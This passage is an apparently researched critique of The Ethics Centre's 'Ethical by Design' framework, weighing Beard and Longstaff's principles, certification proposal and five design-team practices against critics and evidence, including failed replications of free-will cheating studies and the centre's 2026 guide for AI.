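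Beard's remedy is transparency. The 2018 paper says that users should be able to learn who made a device, and he extends this to who paid for it and who gains money or standing from it. This would help in the Epstein case, where the lab concealed the donor. Transparency does much less about the selection of questions, because naming the sponsor of an ethics guide, including one of the Ethics Centre's own, doesn't produce the guides that nobody would sponsor.

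### Are principles worth having?

An analysis that Green cites had found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines by 2019. Munn (2023), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls such principles "largely useless". He says they are meaningless, because people contest them or can't apply them; isolated, because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. The first criticism applies to parts of the 2018 paper. "Maximise good, minimise bad" is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to apply. In the case of COMPAS, two kinds of fairness conflict, and the principle of fairness does not settle which one to choose.

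Green puts more of the blame on companies. Within a company, "ethics" can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance, so two people who call for more ethics may want opposite things. Companies can adopt their critics' language without changing what they do. Green's best example is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team and lost their jobs after the company objected to their paper on the harms of large language models.

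He also thinks most technology ethics concentrates on individual engineers and overlooks the business models that shape their work. This is a serious objection to Beard and Longstaff's paper, which is written for designers. They say a technology company must also get its wages and taxes right, but they treat this as business ethics, separate from design. That separation is hard to maintain when the business model determines the design. A streaming service that earns more when people watch more has a reason to queue the next video, even if its designers have read the paper.

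Legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns against giving up on ethics just because companies abuse it. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Bietti uses "ethics bashing" to mean dismissing moral philosophy as nothing more than ethics boards and publicity. Critics who say that a company is behaving unjustly are making a moral argument themselves. In a later version of the essay, published in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), Bietti argues that morality itself requires effective laws and outside checks on companies. This is close to Beard's position in 2019, but Bietti explains better than he does why ethics and regulation belong together.

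Bietti is less hopeful than Beard about ethics inside companies. An ethics board may recommend fixing a facial recognition system that identifies white people more accurately than black people, but it can rarely ask whether the police should have such a system at all. "Ought before can", the governing principle of the 2018 paper, requires designers to ask that question, which their employers may forbid. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, and Bietti does not credit the company's internal ethics process for the decision.

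### A mark of approval

Beard and Longstaff propose a certification scheme to give their principles some force. Designers would bear the burden of proving that a new technology meets the ethical requirements. An independent third party would check their evidence, and the technology would then receive a mark and go on sale. The evidence must be understandable to a reasonable outsider, available to anyone with an interest in the product, and complete for every relevant principle.

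This is also where the paper is most open to its own criticism. *What is AI Ethics?* (Alpsancar, 2023) divides ethical self-regulation into setting rules, following them and checking compliance, and the scheme would need all three. A company facing seven principles and an assessor would probably draw up a form, and later teams would copy the answers that passed last time. The company might also choose and pay the assessor, which is a worry given Beard's remark about who pays for ethics. Harcourt describes ethics washing as soothing a worry about AI with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British quality mark for products).

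The best reply is the paper's rule for hard cases, "if not, why not, and what else?" If designers say that a principle doesn't apply, or that a suggested solution won't work, they must explain why and give evidence of what they did instead. Australian listed companies already report on their governance under an "if not, why not" rule, but the paper's version is more demanding because it adds "what else?" A maker of a medical implant, for example, couldn't just write that recall was impractical, but would also have to show how it would otherwise protect patients from a fault. No standard answer satisfies the rule, so designers still have to use some judgement.

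It works only if the assessor can reject a bad explanation. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Ben Wagner, a researcher who has studied ethics frameworks, told Canadian parliamentarians that a framework needs external participation, external oversight, transparent decisions and standards that are not arbitrary to be taken seriously. The 2018 scheme has the oversight and much of the transparency. It allows less participation, because people affected by a product can read the evidence and complain about it but have no say in whether the product gets the mark.

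The mark itself may be a mistake, because it reduces a set of reasons to a yes or no, and most buyers would use it to avoid reading the reasons. Relying on a mark is reasonable when the checker is competent and independent, as when people trust electrical safety marks without testing their kettles. But fairness lacks the relatively settled tests that electrical safety has. If a company published its explanations without a mark, critics could challenge its reasoning, and the company would have less to advertise.

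## How would Beard build ethical reasoning into engineering work, and would it help?

An outside assessor sees a product when it is nearly finished. Beard and Longstaff want its designers to ask much earlier whether it should exist at all. In 2019 Beard suggested five ways a team could keep ethical questions in mind.

### Ought before can

Philosophers commonly accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beard and Longstaff add "ought before can", by which they mean that a team should ask why anyone would want to build something before asking whether they can. They hold that no product is useful or original enough to excuse skipping the first question. They quote the mathematician in *Jurassic Park*, who complains that the scientists were too busy finding out whether they could bring back dinosaurs to think about whether they should.

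The order makes practical sense, because dropping an idea in the first week wastes far less time and money than dropping it after two years. But researchers often can't tell what a thing will do until they have built some of it. Beard and Longstaff allow for this. They say nobody should make a technology that can't work reasonably well without breaking one of their principles, except as a test model for improving it. That exception is fine for an app but dangerous for something like the mousepox experiment, where the test itself produced the knowledge that people had reason to fear.

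"Ought before can" is pointless if nobody can stop a technology. Beard and Longstaff find the belief that technology is unstoppable among its opponents as well as its salesmen. People often object to gene editing, for instance, because they imagine it leading to designer babies and a genetically superior class, rather than because of the treatments it may soon provide.

Beard and Longstaff are right to reply that people would have to choose each step on the way there, but early choices make later steps harder to prevent. Once many parents have used a procedure and clinics depend on the income, a government that wants to forbid the next step faces new opposition. Beard and Longstaff rely on much the same point when they warn, against Pinker, that a technology cannot be withdrawn once it has been released.

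### Does fatalism make people behave worse?

The experiments behind their worry about fatalism have not held up well. Vohs and Schooler (2008) reported two of them in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. In the first, 30 people read a passage by the scientist Francis Crick that either argued against free will or discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. They then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. People who had read the passage against free will cheated more often.

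The second experiment had 122 participants in five groups, who earned a dollar for each test problem they solved. Some could secretly overpay themselves. Among these, the people who had first read 15 statements in favour of determinism took the most money. Both effects were large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations.

Large effects found in small groups need to be replicated, and one attempt to replicate the first experiment had already failed by 2015, three years before Beard and Longstaff cited the experiment. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five more studies, with 162 to 982 participants each, and largely failed to reproduce the findings. *Many Labs 5*, a replication with 621 participants, tested whether an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire would reproduce the original result, but they did not. The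 difference in cheating was 0.076 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The team, which included Schooler, found that arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it, but found no evidence that this changed anything else.

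This part of the 2018 paper has therefore lost its support. Beard and Longstaff also cite a study that links belief in free will to better job performance, but that link can't show that the belief improves the work. Their moral argument still holds, because "somebody else will build it" is a poor excuse whether or not hearing it makes engineers cheat.

### The cost of waiting

A more serious objection to asking first is that people may die in the meantime. Pinker, in *The moral imperative for bioethics*, cited an estimate that humanity lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to early death and disability in 2010. Delaying an effective treatment by even a year, he wrote, could mean death or disability for millions. He also argued that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so a policy based on such predictions will almost certainly do more harm than good. People once condemned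 vaccination, anaesthesia and IVF.

Beard's first reply to Pinker, *Bioethics is a moral imperative* (The Conversation, 2015), is weaker than the one he wrote with Longstaff in 2018. He said that a delay which costs lives is unethical only on a utilitarian view, where the right act is the one that does the most good. But on most moral views preventable deaths are a serious harm, even if sometimes an acceptable one. He also said that Pinker wanted all oversight removed, but Pinker had written that research subjects need protection from identifiable harm and that existing safeguards already provided it. In the 2018 paper, Beard and Longstaff treat Pinker more fairly and concede that he is right about the ethical harm of delay.

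Another philosopher, Russell Blackford, mostly took Pinker's side in The Conversation's *Locking horns over bioethics*. He supported rules that address a specific fear, such as the fear that a doctor will prescribe a drug without mentioning its known side effects. He objected to forbidding research in the name of "dignity", because philosophers can't agree on what the word means or whether dignity exists.

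This objection also affects *Ethical by Design*, whose principle of non-instrumentalism relies on dignity. One of its rules of thumb even lets designers limit people's liberty to stop them making undignified choices. But the principle can be quite concrete in use. The paper's case study is reCAPTCHA, which asks a website's visitors to prove they are human by typing distorted words or picking out pictures. Most visitors did not know that their answers were also training AI. Beard and Longstaff suggest that Google could have told them and let them opt out, which makes sense even without a theory of dignity.

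Beard and Pinker were closer on prediction. In 2015 Beard agreed that people predict badly, and gave this as one reason he is not a utilitarian. Three years later he and Longstaff wrote that it is "entirely possible" to predict the different ways people will use a design, if the team takes the time. His five practices depend on this later view. They also have a smaller downside than what Pinker was attacking, since a meeting about a phone game takes up an afternoon, whereas a moratorium on a treatment may lead to deaths.

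### Five practices for a design team

Beard wrote his 2019 essay for Atlassian, and most of it consists of questions for engineers to ask at work.

The first practice is the ethical pre-mortem. Before launch, the team imagines that its product has failed ethically, works back to the causes, and decides whether it can reduce the risk enough to go ahead. When a spokesperson responds to a scandal by promising to look closely at what happened, Beard wants to ask, "Why didn't you do that before you launched?" He wants the pre-mortem to catch harms that companies otherwise investigate only after a scandal.

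Beard borrows a list of questions from the technology ethicist Shannon Vallor. A team would ask how its project could fail for ethical reasons, what combination of causes would be most likely, and what blind spots would lead the team into it. It would also ask why it would fail to act, how it would come to choose the wrong action, and what checks could reduce the risk. The questions about failing to act are the most useful, because they address cases where somebody saw the problem and the company launched anyway, perhaps because everyone's bonus depended on the launch date.

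A pre-mortem can only draw on what the people in the room know. Aubrey Blanche, who wrote The Ethics Centre's 2026 guide for AI, says in a recorded talk (Conffab's *Beyond Silicon Valley*) that a team of similar people often can't say what could go wrong "because it won't go wrong to them". The 2018 paper recommends diverse design teams for much the same reason.

Beard's "Death Star question" is for the individual engineer. In a *Star Wars* novel, the empire builds its planet-destroying weapon by dividing the work among experts who don't know what the other teams are doing. Beard thinks ordinary companies produce the same ignorance without meaning to. He tells engineers to ask what they are helping to build, what their part contributes, whether someone could turn it to a harmful use, and whether the benefits justify the risk. This should catch harms that appear only when a company combines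 the parts. But the question helps only where the company is willing to tell its engineers what they are building, and the empire's managers, who kept the teams apart on purpose, would not have answered it.

Red-teaming comes from computer security, where a company asks people to break into its own system. In Beard's version, once the team has built something it thinks is great, other people try to prove that it isn't. They look for bad trade-offs, users the team never considered, and better solutions. This should catch mistakes that the designers are too attached to their work to see. But ethical critics and designers can keep disagreeing about whether a trade-off was bad, whereas security testers know when they have broken in. Beard also has the red team ask whether the company should have taken on the project at all. The product already exists by then, so following "ought before can" also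 requires asking this at the start.

For the fourth practice, designers imagine a user with no instructions and ask what that person would infer from the product alone. They compare this with how they want people to use it, and check whether they have blocked legitimate uses for no good reason. This should catch mismatches between the designers' intentions and the product's affordances. It is the easiest of the five practices to test, because a team can watch people use the product. The 2018 paper warns that volunteers for such trials may not be varied enough, so companies should look for the users they would otherwise miss.

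Last, the team should show its work, as in a maths exam where the right answer earns one mark and the working earns three. It publicly explains why it built the product, what trade-offs it made, how people might misuse the product, who will have trouble using it, and how likely its good and bad effects are. This should catch decisions that a team is comfortable with only in private. Under the paper's proposal, designers could leave out details that would help people get around safeguards, and an authorised independent body would see the explanation for classified technology.

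The case of an artificial heart shows how little openness may change. In December 2013, surgeons in Paris implanted a heart made by the French company Carmat in a 76-year-old man, who died the following March after the device short-circuited. The heart was small enough for 86 percent of men but only 20 percent of women, and the company said it was not working on a smaller one. Beard and Longstaff praise Carmat for discussing the costs and practical limits candidly, and suggest that it keep looking for a smaller design. So a company can be candid about a product that still excludes most women. Withholding the heart until it fitted everyone would have been worse for the people it could save, which is Pinker's point again. The case is also hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that one failing feature makes a whole product ethically unsatisfactory.

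### "Marines don't do that"

Beard and Longstaff do not think a framework alone is enough. They point out that medicine has clear ethical guidelines and doctors still commit malpractice. Without the right education, people in technology will treat any framework, including this one, as another document to ignore when it is inconvenient.

Beard and Longstaff give the example of a young marine in the Vietnam War who had seen many friends die and was losing sight of the difference between fighters and civilians. An officer found him pointing his rifle at a Vietnamese woman's head. The officer could have recited military law, but just said, "Marines don't do that." The marine stepped back and lowered his weapon. Beard and Longstaff think the words worked because they reminded him of his place in a long tradition. They want designers to have a similar sense of who they are, so that they act well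 even when no manager or regulator can make them.

The story shows how fast an appeal to identity can work when nobody has time to argue. But the officer outranked the marine, and both belonged to an institution that had trained them to think of themselves as marines first. "Engineers don't do that" has no comparable shared meaning, since some engineers build weapons with a clear conscience and others would resign rather than build them. In a technology company, the person with comparable authority may also be the one who wants to launch the product. And identifying as marines didn't always prevent atrocities in Vietnam, where marines killed sixteen women and children at Son Thang in 1970.

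In 2019 Beard gave more practical advice, telling organisations to invest in training, recruit for ethics and reward it. He was amazed that they spend so much on workplace culture and wellbeing days and nothing on ethics. He said the evidence "overwhelmingly proves" that being a good person isn't enough to build ethical products, but he cited none.

Rewards are awkward for Beard because the same essay warns companies against taking up ethics for gain. A bonus for holding pre-mortems gives engineers a reason to hold them but no extra reason to find problems. Protecting the people who raise problems would be safer.

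### Do codes and ethics staff change decisions?

The clearest evidence on whether codes of ethics help comes from a controlled study that van Maanen mentions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, but this made no observable difference to their decisions.

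The result suggests that a document won't change engineers, as Beard and Longstaff themselves say. It is also narrow, because participants saw a code once and answered questions about imaginary cases, whereas a pre-mortem is a conversation among colleagues about their own product. A fair test of Beard's method would compare teams that hold a pre-mortem with teams that hold an ordinary review, with outsiders counting the harms each group missed. Beard reports no trial of this kind for any of the five practices.

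The practices would face obstacles that Ali and colleagues (2023) documented in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, an interview study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches, and to express ethics in the metrics those companies reward. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues they relied on. People who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

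That setting discourages engineers from asking the Death Star question, because they have to ask it of someone with power over their jobs. A pre-mortem is a little safer, because the whole team has agreed to look for problems and nobody has to volunteer as the critic. But a manager can still cancel the meeting when the deadline gets close.

Teams that do hold these discussions will find that principles conflict. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), another interview study, found tensions and trade-offs among eight principles, including privacy, transparency and fairness. In *The 3D model of ethical AI practice*, Ball and Helliwell (2025) offer organisations a model with clear decision points, but say it is not a panacea. Their model, like Beard's essay, is a proposal, and people who follow a clear procedure can still make the same decisions as before.

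### The 2026 guide for AI

In May 2026 The Ethics Centre published *Ethical by Design: Good Technology Principles for AI*. Its author, Blanche, directs the Centre's advisory work and spent more than 13 years in technology companies. She was at Atlassian when it published Beard's five practices.

Like the 2018 paper, the guide has eight principles, and it keeps the paper's commitments to human dignity, anticipating harm and having a genuine purpose. The Centre now calls "ought before can" the framework's central question. Before asking whether an AI system is feasible or profitable, an organisation should ask whether the system's purpose is legitimate, its means are ethical and its burdens are shared fairly.

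According to the Centre, the guide also covers the environmental damage from training and running AI, the hidden labour of people who label data and moderate content, and the risks of synthetic media. The first two concerns go back to the 2018 paper, which treated ecosystems as valuable in themselves and objected to reCAPTCHA using people's labour without their knowledge. Paid data workers differ from reCAPTCHA users because they know they are doing the work, though they may still have little choice about it.

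Blanche describes these workers' conditions in her talk. Tasks disappear from a queue if workers don't take them quickly, and workers who miss them get less of the well-paid work later. Some companies attract educated workers with offers of $150 an hour and then lower the rate. Others expose people to disturbing material without mental health support. Blanche calls these conditions design choices and tells companies to ask their suppliers about pay and breaks. This is good advice, and it is more specific about the people who make a product than anything in the 2018 paper.

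Her environmental advice is less certain. She says training usually does more damage than use, and recommends smaller, carefully chosen datasets. This may be right for a model with few users, but a company trains a particular model once, and every query adds to the damage from running it.

The guide is also for organisations deciding whether to deploy AI, but "ought before can" offers less protection at that stage. A bank that refuses to buy a lending model protects its own customers, but the model already exists and other banks can buy it. The bank's refusal can't provide the protection that Beard and Longstaff valued most, which is that the technology doesn't exist.

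The guide's web page describes it as "more than a compliance checklist", with practical actions for each principle. Whether that is true depends on the reader, because a manager can tick off a practical action more easily than a principle, and can do so without the "careful, honest ethical reasoning" that the Centre asks for. The Ethics Centre's *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026) says the guide will also be the basis of the Centre's paid advice on AI. This gives the Centre a commercial reason to make the guide easy to adopt.

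In the talk, Blanche suggests that companies decide before deployment what failure would make them switch a system off, and that they give people a visible way to report harm and have it put right. This would make a checklist harder to satisfy with paperwork. A team that has named its threshold in advance can't easily move it unnoticed.
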